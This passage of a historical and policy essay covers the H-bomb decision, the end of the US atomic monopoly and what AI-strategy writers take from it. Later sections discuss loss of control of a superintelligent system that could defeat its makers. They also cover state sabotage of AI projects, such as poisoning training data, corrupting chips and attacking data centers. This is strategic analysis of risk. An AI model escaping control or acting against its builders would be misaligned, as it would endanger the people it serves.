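The last row includes the five emergency bombs based on Mike that the Americans built in January 1954. It is based on the assumption that the Soviets could easily have turned their 1953 device into a weapon. The physicist Herbert York thought they could have, but saw little point in it. In a 1954 statement Strauss, by then chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, described the Soviet device's yield as well beyond the range of regular fission. It was well beyond the yield of ordinary fission bombs, but King, a fission bomb the Americans had tested nine months before the Soviet test, had a larger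 yield. Bethe had first proposed King as a substitute for the hydrogen bomb.

The three-year figure is the one that matters most, since only the two-stage design allowed explosions of almost any size.

### Would the Soviets have held back?

There is little sign that the Soviets would have gone without the hydrogen bomb if the Americans had. If they would have, the United States would have been much safer without the crash program. The Soviet government had physicists studying the weapon by June 1948. That autumn one of them, Andrei Sakharov, proposed the layered design, and in March 1949 his colleague Vitaly Ginzburg suggested lithium deuteride as the fuel. The bomb tested in August 1953 used both ideas, so the Soviets had its main features ten months before Truman announced the crash program.

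Sakharov, who became the best-known Soviet dissident and had no reason to defend Stalin, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin and Beria already understood what the weapon could do and that nothing would have dissuaded them from building it. He thought they would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. Sakharov was a junior physicist in 1949 and did not sit in on such decisions, so this is an informed guess, but it fits the dates. Bundy, in The New York Review of Books, also found no evidence that the Soviets hesitated.

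The Soviets had already been studying the hydrogen bomb, but their government did not order its development until 26 February 1950, less than four weeks after Truman's announcement. The timing suggests that the announcement at least sped up the decision. The decree might have come anyway, because the Soviets had tested their fission bomb six months earlier and were ready for the next project. Truman's order for a crash program, issued on 10 March, came too late to have caused the decree.

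The Soviets would probably have built a hydrogen bomb whatever Truman did, but it is less clear that they would have built a two-stage one by 1955.

### What they learned from the Americans

In March 1948 Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviets papers describing the American hydrogen bomb design of the time, a long cylinder of deuterium that never worked. Bethe explained in a secret 1952 history that nearly every important assumption behind the design had turned out to be wrong. He wrote that Americans could "only be happy" if the Soviets had followed Fuchs, because it would have wasted Soviet effort. Hirsch and Mathews (1990) published this history in *The H-Bomb* after getting the government to release most of it.

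Bethe was half right. The Soviets did work on a version of the cylinder, which they called the pipe, and gave it up only in December 1953. But although the bomb described in Fuchs's papers would not work, the papers still helped the Soviets by prompting them to put better people on the problem. They set up a second group of theorists under Igor Tamm, and one of its members, Sakharov, came up with the layered bomb.

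Hirsch and Mathews argue that the Americans gave away the real secret in Mike's fallout. Fusion fuel that burns at very high density leaves distinctive proportions of isotopes in the debris, from which a good laboratory could infer that the fuel had been compressed far harder than chemical explosives can manage. Bethe told them that Mike's debris could "definitely" have helped the Soviets, who would have needed about three years to use the information. Hirsch and Mathews found that British scientists did learn the key to the design this way, using debris from the 1955 Soviet test that the United States had given them.

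The Soviet record makes it doubtful that Soviet scientists learned how the American hydrogen bomb worked from the debris of the Mike test in 1952. After the test, Beria told them to spare no effort on the layered bomb, which was the wrong design for matching Mike. They also kept working on another design, called the pipe, for another year. They did not work through a two-stage design in detail until January 1954, and did not realize until that spring that radiation could compress the second stage. They would hardly have spent the 14 months after Mike this way if they had worked out its design from the debris. Soviet equipment for collecting and analyzing fallout also seems to have been too poor to make that possible.

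Bethe had another reason to suspect that fallout had helped the Soviets. He thought the American discovery was "a series of accidents". One was that the designers of a 1951 test called George happened to choose a mechanism that carried energy by radiation, when they could have used either of two others. He wrote in 1952 that it would be a remarkable coincidence if the Soviets took a similar course. If they found the idea without the fallout, as looks likely, it was probably easier to find than Bethe believed.

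The Americans still helped the Soviets less directly, by showing that a much bigger explosion was possible. York argues in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that without that demonstration the Soviets would probably have needed some years longer to take such a large and novel step. This seems right, because it is much easier to keep looking for a better design when you know one exists.

### If the United States had waited

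York tried to work out what would have happened if Truman had followed the General Advisory Committee's advice and the Soviets had gone ahead anyway. In his worst plausible case, the Soviets still test a two-stage bomb in November 1955. The Americans start a crash program after the Soviet explosion of August 1953 and, at the pace of the real program, test a device like Mike in April 1956, five months after the Soviets. York thought the Americans might have tested one as early as September 1955, two months before the Soviets, because they would have had faster computers and more experience with fusion by then.

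York did not think a few months either way would have mattered, because it usually takes several years to get from one successful test to a large number of bombs, and the Americans could produce more of them. In the case York considered most probable, the Soviets would not have tested a two-stage bomb until 1957 or 1958, well after the Americans. There was also a small chance that the delay would have lasted until Eisenhower and Khrushchev were both in power, and they were more interested in arms control than Truman and Stalin had been.

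York's argument is weakest in assuming that the Americans would have found the two-stage design on schedule. George was a response to the first Soviet fission test, and Teller's idea grew out of George. Without a hydrogen bomb program, George might not have happened and the idea might have come later. York can fairly reply that whatever made the design hard for the Americans to find would have made it hard for the Soviets too. Even if the Soviets had held a monopoly on the hydrogen bomb for a year or two, the United States would still have had a far larger stockpile of fission bombs, plus King for any target that needed a very large explosion.

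Strauss disagreed, writing that if the United States had begun only after the Soviet test, there was "no reason to believe" it would have had time to catch up. Given York's dates, this is almost certainly wrong. He assumed that the Soviets would have risked a war with only a few untried bombs while the Americans could still have destroyed their cities.

Bundy accepted York's technical case but not the political one. He thought no president could have renounced the weapon, watched the Soviets appear to pull ahead, and escaped terrible political damage. That is probably true, but it shows only that the program was good for Truman, not that it made the country safer.

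Both countries got the weapon, and it frightened the people in charge of it. In March 1954 Churchill wrote to Eisenhower that four or five of the latest bombs would obliterate several million people in London, and three days later the Soviet premier, Georgy Malenkov, said publicly that a new world war would mean the end of world civilization. Holloway argues that by the middle of the decade each leader knew that nuclear war was unacceptable and that the others knew it too. Their generals, however, still planned to strike first if an attack seemed to be coming. Leaders may well have become more careful, but a mistake would now do far more damage.

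### The panel of 1952

The last serious attempt to stop the hydrogen bomb came in the months before the Mike test. In April 1952 Acheson appointed five consultants on disarmament, among them Oppenheimer, Vannevar Bush and Allen Dulles, the deputy director of the CIA. The State Department's *Memorandum for the Files* (1952) records that on 6 May they made Oppenheimer their chairman, decided to ask Bundy to be their secretary, and broadened their own terms of reference. Later that month they agreed to propose postponing the test.

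They wanted to use the delay to seek a ban on testing thermonuclear weapons. Like the pledge that Fermi and Rabi had suggested in 1949, the ban would have relied on detecting tests from a distance, so neither side would have needed inspectors on its soil. The panel also argued that:

- a successful American test would prove the bomb possible and push the Soviets to match it
- the debris might tell them how it worked
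- the United States and its allies had more large cities and industrial areas for such bombs to destroy than the Soviet bloc did
- the Soviets were short of fissionable material and would get more destruction out of it with hydrogen bombs

The United States could afford to wait, they thought, because it was so far ahead in fission bombs.

Bush took the idea to Acheson in person. The Mike test was due three days before the presidential election, and Bush thought it wrong to leave a new president with a more dangerous world that he had no part in choosing.

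Paul Nitze argued that if a ban favored the United States, the Soviets would use it to catch up and then break it with a test of their own. He also warned that outside monitoring might someday stop working, and that the Soviets would never accept inspectors if it did. He hoped that an American hydrogen bomb might instead scare them into a disarmament agreement.

Events went against Nitze's last argument, since the United States had its lead from 1952 to 1955 and got no such agreement. His worry about future monitoring was reasonable. But the Americans detected the Soviet test of August 1953 and could tell from the debris that fusion had played a part, so a Soviet violation that year would have been obvious.

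Cheating was a harder problem. Under a ban, the Soviets could have gone on designing bombs in secret and then tested one, but the Americans could have done the same. In the summer of 1952 the Americans had Mike designed and largely built, while the Soviets had not yet worked out a two-stage design. If both sides had started testing again on the same day, the United States would have been far ahead, though Nitze could not have known how far.

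A ban would also have had to define carefully what it prohibited. Bundy later imagined a ban on any thermonuclear explosion large enough to leave traces in the international atmosphere. Taken literally, that would have stopped tests of the boosted fission bombs that even the General Advisory Committee had wanted.

The panel never had much chance. It was still unsure of its views in July, when a letter sent to Dulles with the minutes of its June meeting warned that "the actual state of our deliberations is far from clear" (CIA files, 1952). Its report arrived in September, about eight weeks before the test. Many of the bomb's old opponents had left office or changed their minds. Meanwhile, the Pentagon was pushing to intensify the program. In *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program*, acting secretary of defense William Foster wrote to Acheson and Gordon Dean that recent progress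 was so significant that a special committee should reexamine the whole effort.

In October Acheson and Robert Lovett, the secretary of defense, quickly dismissed the proposal at a National Security Council meeting, and Lovett suggested destroying the papers on it. Truman never saw the proposal. He did hear a separate suggestion to wait until after the election, and let it be known that he wouldn't mind a short delay if someone found a technical reason for it. A commissioner flew to the Pacific to look for one, but the test went ahead on time because of the weather forecast. Two years later Oppenheimer's wish to postpone Mike was among the charges against him at his security hearing.

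Bundy wrote his account thirty years later and, as the panel's former secretary, was not a neutral judge, but he was fairly hard on his own side. He concluded that Truman had made the right decision in 1950 "on the issue as presented", which was whether to build the bomb or renounce it alone. He complained that nobody had presented the third choice, a ban that each side could check for itself. He blamed secrecy, a president who asked too few questions, and the two camps' loathing of each other, which he suspected had driven Oppenheimer into a flat opposition that was easy to reject. He did not claim that Stalin would have agreed to a ban, only that it had to come before the first test and that no one tried to get one.

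This is persuasive, although it leaves out bad luck in the timing. Stalin had rejected every earlier American plan and would very likely have rejected this one. But he died in March 1953, four months after Mike, and a year later Malenkov was warning of the end of civilization. A delay of even six months would have put the offer to Stalin's successors, though nobody in Washington could have counted on that in 1952.

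### What rearmament bought

The much larger program that followed the invasion of South Korea is harder to judge because it did so many things at once. In Europe, it backed the North Atlantic Treaty's promise with an army under a single commander. By February 1951 the government had decided to have a total of six American divisions there. According to Ojserkis, the United States shipped its allies 1.5 million tons of military equipment between March 1950 and June 1951, including 4,000 tanks and combat vehicles, and more than half of the equipment went to Western Europe. From the start of the Korean War to the end of 1952, Congress provided $15.9 billion in military aid, compared with about $12 billion for the entire Marshall Plan for Europe's economic recovery.

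This briefly gave the United States a way to answer a small Soviet attack without atomic war, as NSC-68 had recommended. American defense spending had tripled between 1950 and 1953, and Eisenhower thought the spending was damaging the economy. In October 1953 he adopted a policy of again relying on the threat of nuclear retaliation. Holloway notes that the Soviets still had overwhelming conventional superiority around Berlin in 1958.

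The new money allowed the United States to keep fighting in Korea while it sent troops to Germany. It probably did little to stop the Chinese offensive, which slowed in January 1951, before factories could have delivered much. Evidence from Russian archives suggests that Stalin's death led to the armistice of July 1953, though Eisenhower later credited his own nuclear threats.

Charles Bohlen, who had argued with Nitze over Soviet aims in 1950, came to think the American response had gone too far. By his count, the United States had about 450 bases in 36 countries by 1955, which he attributed to an "overinterpretation" of what the communists wanted.

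### The Soviet build-up of 1950 and 1951

If the Soviets were already arming, the American program was a reply to them. If they armed because of it, some of the safety the United States bought was lost again. Both seem to have happened. These are the estimates that Ojserkis gives for Soviet military spending:

| Year | Soviet military spending | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1949 | $13.4 billion | |
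| 1950 | $15.5 billion | 16% |
| 1951 | $20.1 billion | 30% |

Soviet spending had been rising before 1950, and at least part of that year's increase must have come before the Americans started to rearm in the summer. The Soviets therefore moved first, though not by much. The 1951 increase was the largest in percentage terms between 1945 and 1970, and Ojserkis thinks it was a reaction to the West. The Soviets knew what the Americans were doing. American newspapers printed the approximate size of the new forces, and Donald Maclean, a Soviet spy who ran the American desk at the British Foreign Office, probably passed on what Truman and the British prime minister said to each other in December 1950.

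But the dates alone don't show whether the Soviets were responding to American rearmament or to the Korean War, in which American troops were fighting China near the Soviet border by 1951. The Soviets stationed 20,000 to 25,000 men near North Korea that year. Their armed forces grew from 2.8 million men in 1948 to nearly 6 million by the spring of 1953, but without figures for the years between, it is impossible to say how much of that growth came before the war began in June 1950.

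The American increase was in any case far larger. Soviet spending rose by less than $7 billion in two years, under a quarter of what the Americans added to their military budget in the second half of 1950 alone. (Dollar figures for Soviet spending are rough.)

In January 1951 Stalin told the leaders of the communist countries of Eastern Europe to build up their armies as well. He may have wanted Western spies to learn of the speech, so it is uncertain evidence of what he feared. But Holloway writes that in the early 1950s Stalin adopted the idea of an approaching year of maximum danger, much like the one in NSC-68. After he died, his successors dropped the idea and cut back the conventional forces he had built up. Eisenhower's government moved away from it too in October 1953.

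## What writers on AI strategy conclude from the atomic precedent

Writers on AI strategy often compare AI with nuclear weapons, but few discuss the end of the American monopoly. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history but never mentions the Soviet test of August 1949.

Some of these works study the early nuclear years, usually the period between the discovery of fission in 1938 and the first bomb, or the failed attempts at international control after the war. Others borrow strategic ideas such as deterrence, which were mostly developed when both superpowers had large arsenals. The rest propose international bodies like the International Atomic Energy Agency, or use nuclear power as a model for domestic safety regulation. So most of this literature covers the race to build the bomb and the later standoff,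 but skips the years when one country's lead was shrinking.

Critics of the nuclear comparison object that AI is a general-purpose technology, that private companies develop it, and that software is much harder to track than uranium. Hatz replies that most authors take concepts from nuclear policy, draw warnings from what failed, or use the radical proposals of the 1940s to show that governments can consider such things, rather than trying to copy the policy. In Hatz's view, none of these uses requires the two technologies to be very similar. That is a little generous, because a warning also depends on some similarity. The failure of the American control plan of 1946 is a lesson for AI only if a rival would now reject a similar offer for similar reasons.

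Copying a nuclear program needs the closest similarity of all, and that is what the best-known American proposal would do.

### Win the race and keep the lead

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* recommends first that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI at least as good as people across all cognitive domains. It calls for multiyear contracts for the leading AI, cloud and data center companies. It also calls for the secretary of defense to give AI equipment a "DX rating", the highest priority in military procurement, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders first. All 12 members of the commission, which advises Congress, approved the report.

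The commission took its model from the wartime project, which left the United States as the only country with the bomb. The comparison leaves out that the Soviets later caught up, partly by spying on that project.

Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, argued that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage, and that the survival of the free world would depend on reaching it before China did. He compared the military advantage to that of nuclear weapons. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how similar beliefs spread among Biden administration officials after the release of ChatGPT. They came to think that AGI was near, would arrive suddenly, and would give lasting dominance to whoever had it first. They tried to slow China by restricting its access to chips.

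The case for racing is strongest if AI can speed up AI research. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, oppose a race for monopoly but explain how such a speedup might happen. Suppose a company builds a system that does world-class research at 100 times human speed and runs 10,000 copies. Even if overall progress became only ten times as fast, a decade of AI development would take a year.

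If China reached the same point three months later, the United States would by then have made two and a half years of progress at the old pace. Even if China then sped up by the same amount and stayed three months behind, the gap in capability between the two countries' systems would be ten times as large as before. Fission bombs did not help anyone invent better bombs faster. An advocate of racing can therefore accept that the atomic monopoly lasted only four years and still expect an AI lead to matter more. But the advocate has to explain what the United States would do with a three-month lead in AI that it could not do with a four-year monopoly on the bomb.

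Spying could also shorten the lead. According to Hatz's survey, Toby Ord studied Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project and concluded that even security like that at Los Alamos would not keep the key ideas of AI secret. Rival teams would stay close behind, leaving the leader little time to make its systems safe. This is probably the best reply to the commission, because it uses the commission's own precedent.

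The Trump administration also talks of winning, but it wants to spread American AI widely. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, describes the country as "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI and compares this to the space race, not the atomic one. Officials expected the benefits to go to whoever had the largest AI ecosystem, meaning the chips, models and applications that other countries adopt. They wanted to export American AI to allies and encourage companies to release open models that anyone can download. This would make little sense if they wanted a monopoly like the atomic one, which depended on secrecy.

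Publicly seeking dominance through exports could make allies more reluctant to buy American technology. Vivek Chilukuri pointed out in *Noteworthy* (2025), an annotated copy of the plan from the Washington think tank CNAS, that allies already worry about depending on that technology.

That November, the White House launched a program for AI in science and called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". Again, the comparison was with the wartime project, not the loss of the monopoly.

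### Plan for a capable rival

The end of the monopoly does appear in work by people who think that leads do not last. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, an Asia Society paper from spring 2026, Graylin points out that America's nuclear monopoly "lasted just four years", though this is only one sentence in a long argument.

Graylin argues that AI has no finish line, because rivals can reproduce each advance. He estimates that the American lead had shrunk to two or three months even as Washington tightened its controls on chips. Cheap Chinese models were close to the best American ones, so he expects the advantage to go to the country that uses AI most widely. A short lead would be of little use to the military, because approving a model for secret work can take more than a year. He writes that the advantage could disappear within weeks or months unless the United States was willing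 to use an untested system in an all-out attack on China.

Graylin gives the example of Anthropic's Mythos model, which was so good at cybersecurity that some people took it as proof that the United States was winning. OpenAI soon had a publicly available model that was about as good. But OpenAI is also American, so the example is better evidence about leads between companies than about leads between countries.

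Graylin also uses the stag hunt game, in which two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, while either can catch a hare alone. He thinks the United States is chasing the stag, superintelligence, by itself while China collects hares, the practical uses of AI in factories and hospitals. The comparison assumes that one country couldn't build superintelligence alone, which is what the two sides disagree about.

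The writer Dan Wang, quoted by Sam Roggeveen in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, makes a more careful version of the argument. Wang thinks Chinese companies are close enough to follow quickly if an American one builds superintelligence. Unless the advantage is immediately decisive, he doubts that the United States could keep a monopoly, "just as it could not keep it over the bomb". Those who favor racing could still be right, but only if the first country can do something irreversible before the second catches up.

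Roggeveen adds that it mattered greatly who got the bomb first in the Second World War, but that coming second, third or fourth may have mattered much less in the Cold War. Whether AI is a race therefore depends on whether it will be a more important weapon than the bomb, and on which of the two conflicts the rivalry with China resembles. Evidence from the years after 1949 supports him, since the United States had a three-year lead in two-stage hydrogen bombs and still did not get a disarmament agreement.

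Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, questions whether there is a single AI lead. *The Myth of the AI Race*, his 2026 article in Foreign Affairs, treats the best models, computing power, the standards other countries adopt, and AI in robots, factories and weapons as separate areas of competition. The United States is ahead in models and far ahead in computing power, but Chinese companies may do better at selling slightly weaker, cheaper systems abroad and at putting AI into machines. Kahl thought this had become more likely in December 2025, when President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its second most powerful chip to approved Chinese customers. He expects "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", with each country leading in some areas, and wants Washington to prepare for a long competition while working with China on shared risks.

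Kahl had made much the same argument the year before. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre counted at least five races, including one to bring AI into national security organizations and one to bring it into the economy. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, go further and argue that the competition is not a race and not worth pursuing. Kahl's article mentions the Cold War nuclear buildup only as an example of a competition that Washington treated as having one finish line.

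A supporter of racing could reply that Kahl's separate competitions would not stay separate. If AGI could do most of the work of engineers and planners, the first country to have it could use it to design better robots and factories. Kahl's argument is stronger for AI that remains a set of useful products than for the kind the commission had in mind.

The four-year figure is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it measures only how long the monopoly lasted. American superiority lasted much longer, so a country can lose a monopoly quickly and stay well ahead for years. Graylin partly allows for this, conceding that chip controls might provide useful time if a war came. The events of 1949 do support planning for a rival that has the technology, even if it has less of it.

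### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the AI company Scale. They doubt that a government could gain a monopoly on advanced AI, because its rivals would sabotage the project first.

Some writers on AI strategy argue that a country's rivals have reason to fear its superintelligence project whether it succeeds or fails. If the country alone had superintelligence, it might find an enemy's nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defense good enough to stop retaliation. The enemy could then no longer deter an attack. If the country lost control of its system instead, its rivals would be in danger as well.

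Hendrycks and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to act on that fear. A government could bribe or blackmail employees, corrupt the data used to train a model, or quietly make the chips fail more often. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on the data center's cooling and power, and as a last resort it could use missiles. Burying a data center would protect it from some of this, but spies and hackers could still get in, construction could take three to five times as long, and the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars.

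If every government understands this, none should expect to finish a project its rivals find intolerable. Hendrycks and colleagues call the result mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither side could attack without being destroyed in return. They believe something like it already exists.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue against the commission's proposal for a new Manhattan Project. They say it would need a huge site that satellites could see, many of its best researchers would have to be Chinese nationals, and China would not wait quietly for the United States to finish. They also worry that officials afraid of losing to China might accept a 10 percent or greater chance of losing control of an AI. The physicist Arthur Compton, by comparison, would accept no more than about a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic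 test would ignite the atmosphere.

To maintain MAIM, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make clear which actions would lead to which responses, build large data centers away from cities, and improve their cyberattacks so that they don't need to use missiles. They also want governments to let rivals inspect the biggest projects, so that nobody attacks a data center that only runs a chatbot.

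The paper describes the American atomic monopoly in general terms, as an attempt at unchallenged command that eventually gave way to deterrence, and does not base its argument on 1949. Its examples of preventive thinking are a proposal by Bertrand Russell for nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union and the American government's discussion in the early 1960s of crippling China's nuclear program. Russell's position was more complicated than the paper suggests.

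In both examples the country that was ahead considered attacking one that was catching up. MAIM mostly concerns the opposite case, where the country that is behind attacks the leader. The Soviet Union was behind from 1945 to 1949, and instead of attacking, it spied on the American program and built its own bomb. This is only weak evidence against MAIM, because Stalin had no easy way to destroy American plants from a distance, and cyberattacks may give a government one now.

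A more serious objection is that a rival would have to know when to act. Mutual assured destruction calls for retaliation after an unmistakable attack, whereas MAIM requires a government to act before a project succeeds, based on its estimate of how close the project is. Graylin observes that neither Washington nor Beijing knew much about what the Chinese company DeepSeek had achieved before its January 2025 release. A government that misjudges an American project could attack too late, or start a crisis over a harmless one.

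The most covert sabotage may also do little to deter anyone. Hendrycks and colleagues favor covert attacks because the victim may blame an ordinary technical fault, but a victim who does so will fix the fault and continue. An open attack makes the threat much clearer but is also far more likely to start a war. Inspections would help with the timing problem, though they would require some of the cooperation that MAIM is supposed to make less necessary.

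### The Manhattan Trap

Supporters of an AI race assume that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about survival. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept these assumptions and argue that they make racing a bad idea.

If both are true, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack it. Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons it might not. China might not realize what superintelligence means, but then the United States would have no Chinese project to race against. The United States might hide its project, but the data centers and electricity involved make that unlikely. Or China might think it could win, but then the race would be so close that the United States would have no time to spare for safety.

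Better security would not solve the problem. If Chinese spies can steal the research, China keeps up, and if they can't, China has more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman cite the Manhattan Project leaks on this point but, like Hendrycks and colleagues, do not discuss 1949. Stalin relied on spies, so the atomic case shows how a rival can keep up by stealing research, but it offers little evidence about whether a rival that can't steal it would attack.

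If AI did give one country a decisive advantage, losing control of it would also be more dangerous. A system that could defeat any army could defeat the army of the country that built it. It would probably have to improve very suddenly to get so far ahead of other countries' systems, which would leave little time to test ways of controlling it. Even if the system obeyed, the few people in charge of it would have the same overwhelming power over other Americans that the country had over its rivals, and they could use it to end the democracy the project was meant to protect.

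Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if the other does, but would rather race if the other races. They illustrate this with payoffs, shown here with the American one first. (The paper's own table appears to have the 0 and the 2 the wrong way round for the game its text describes.)

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
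| **The United States holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **The United States races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If *q* is the chance that China holds back, holding back is worth 10*q* to the United States and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*. Holding back is better whenever *q* is above one in nine, or about 11 percent. This is why Katzke and Futerman think an agreement could work even if inspectors might miss some cheating.

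The result depends heavily on the score of 0 for being the only country to hold back. That is just one point worse than the score for a race between two countries, although the paper assumes that being at a rival's mercy is among the worst things that can happen to a state. If the score were −50, the United States would have to be more than 86 percent sure that China would also hold back before doing so itself. Advocates of the hydrogen bomb reasoned this way about a Soviet monopoly in 1949. Katzke and Futerman can reply that a race to superintelligence might well end in war or loss of control, which would make it almost as bad as losing. The underlying disagreement is about how bad the race itself would be.

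The paper also makes the same point with probabilities. Suppose American officials see a 10 percent chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if they don't. If they consider the two outcomes equally bad, they will build it. An agreement would change their minds only if it brought the chance of China building it below 10 percent.

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that any such agreement would hold. They argue that armed forces want the abilities a treaty would ban, and that without a way to verify compliance, each side would suspect the other of working in secret and continue its own work. Katzke and Futerman answer that an enormous data center is hard to hide and easy to tell apart from most civilian AI. They admit that this would change if developers could spread the work over many sites or use far fewer chips.

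*The Manhattan Trap* criticizes a race to superintelligence, which Katzke and Futerman distinguish from a general lead in technology. They think the United States could pursue that lead without such a race. Their criticism therefore applies much more to Aschenbrenner than to the Trump administration's export plans.

Sabotage and treaties both depend on knowing what a rival is doing. If intelligence agencies can find a project and judge its progress well enough to disable it in time, they can probably also check whether a government is keeping an agreement. The pledge Fermi and Rabi proposed in 1949 could rely on detecting test explosions. A company could train and test a superintelligent system without any explosion, so a rival would have to judge the project from its buildings, chips and electricity use.

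## Whether a narrowing AI gap would set off the same reactions

The best Chinese AI models of 2026 were probably between four and eight months behind the best American ones. The Soviet Union tested its first fission bomb four years after the United States did, so the American lead in AI is already much shorter than the atomic lead that ended in 1949. But the AI lead has not ended, and people who measure it disagree about how fast it is shrinking.

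### How far behind China is

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI found that every model at the top of the index since 2023 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. The gap ranged from four to 14 months.

Converting a gap on the index into months takes some judgment. In December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152.0, and DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model from the same month, scored 144.6. According to Epoch AI, the top score had been rising by 14 points a year, so the 7.4-point gap equaled a little over six months. But the first American model to score about as high as DeepSeek-V3.2 was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, from March 2025, and counting from its release gives eight months. The margin of error on DeepSeek's score spanned about six points, or five months at the same rate.

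For 2026, Epoch AI compares open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones. The strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so this roughly serves as a comparison between China and the United States. These models have lagged by an average of four months, and by 8 points. At the old rate of improvement, gaining 8 points would have taken almost seven months, so the top American models were probably improving faster than before. Chinese companies can therefore reduce their lag in months without narrowing the gap in ability.

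The US government's testing center, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), estimated somewhat longer gaps. In April 2026, it put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind (CAISI, 2026). CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) then rated a Chinese model released in June as level overall with an American model from December, a gap of six months, and level at cyberattacks with one from February, a gap of four months.

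The best evidence that the gap has narrowed comes from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). It found that recent open-weight models were four to seven months behind at cyberattacks, compared with six to ten through most of 2025 (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*).

On 16 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. It went straight to the top of a ranking of models by how well they build web pages, the first Chinese model to do so, according to The Decoder. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) announced the next day that America's "commanding lead" was gone. A week later UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind the best American models at cyberattacks. How big the gap looks depends heavily on the test:

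| Test | Chinese model | Its result | Leading American result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web page code, rated by users | Kimi K3 | 1,679 | 1,631 |
| Graduate-level science questions | GLM-5.2 | 91.4% | 95.5% |
| Rewriting software in another programming language | GLM-5.2 | 41.7% | 80.1% |
| Building attacks on a browser's code engine | GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 57.2% |
| Average step reached in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Kimi K3 | 17 | 28.5 |
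| Hardest tier of expert-level mathematics | Kimi K3 | about 39% | close to 90% |

News reports often give the gap as a percentage, which is less useful. Stanford's AI Index put it at 2.7 percent in March 2026 and called it "effectively closed", according to Business Today (2026). ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 percent in June, down from 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 percent in October. Two models that both get more than 90 percent of the answers right can be only a few points apart, however different they are at harder work. CAISI keeps its test of rewriting software private, so developers can't train for it, and GLM-5.2 scored about half as well on it as the best American model.

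By the end of the year, it was not even clear that the gap was narrowing. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on copying from American models. Kimi K3 may also have been a smaller advance than it seemed, since its preliminary score on Epoch's index fell exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models, as thezvi points out in *On Kimi K3*.

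All these estimates compare models that outsiders can test. "Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release", published by Axios in November 2026, reported that both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones. If so, the American lead may be longer than the estimates show. It may also be growing because, as CFR suggests, American companies use AI to speed up work on their next models. Chinese companies may hold models back too. Each government can ask its own companies what they have, but has to guess what the other country's companies have.

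### How the two cases differ

AI differs from the atomic bomb in ways that affect how a government would react to losing its lead. This table gives the likely effect of each difference on the chance of a crash program or an attack, compared with 1949.

| | The atomic monopoly | The AI lead | Crash program | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The news** | One test | A stream of releases | More likely | Less likely |
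| **The goal** | A threshold | A moving frontier | More likely | Less likely, unless leaders see a threshold |
| **The builders** | Governments | Mostly private companies | Less likely, since companies are already racing | Less likely |
| **The technology** | A weapon | A general technology that could endanger its maker | Could go either way | Could go either way |
| **Retaliation** | The Soviets had no atomic weapons in 1945 | Both countries have nuclear weapons | More likely | Much less likely |

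The Soviet test was a single event that Truman could announce and Congress could demand a response to. In AI, a smaller shock comes every few months. DeepSeek's release in January 2025 cut the value of American technology stocks by a trillion dollars, and according to Fortune (2026), analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Kimi K3 until early in the year after its release. Each release gives people who already want a crash program another chance to ask for one. But outsiders can also test a released model and find its limits, as they did with Kimi K3 within a week. Nobody in Washington could do that with the Soviet bomb. A stream of releases also makes an attack less likely, because there is no obvious last moment to act.

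*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, includes a disagreement about whether a faster race would be safer. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period before AGI in which governments are unsure what their rivals have and may miscalculate, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that speed is the problem, because companies and countries in a hurry cut corners on safety and security. Kimi K3 is some evidence for Kreps on openness, but it doesn't show that a faster race would be an open one, and competition gives companies reasons to keep their best work secret.

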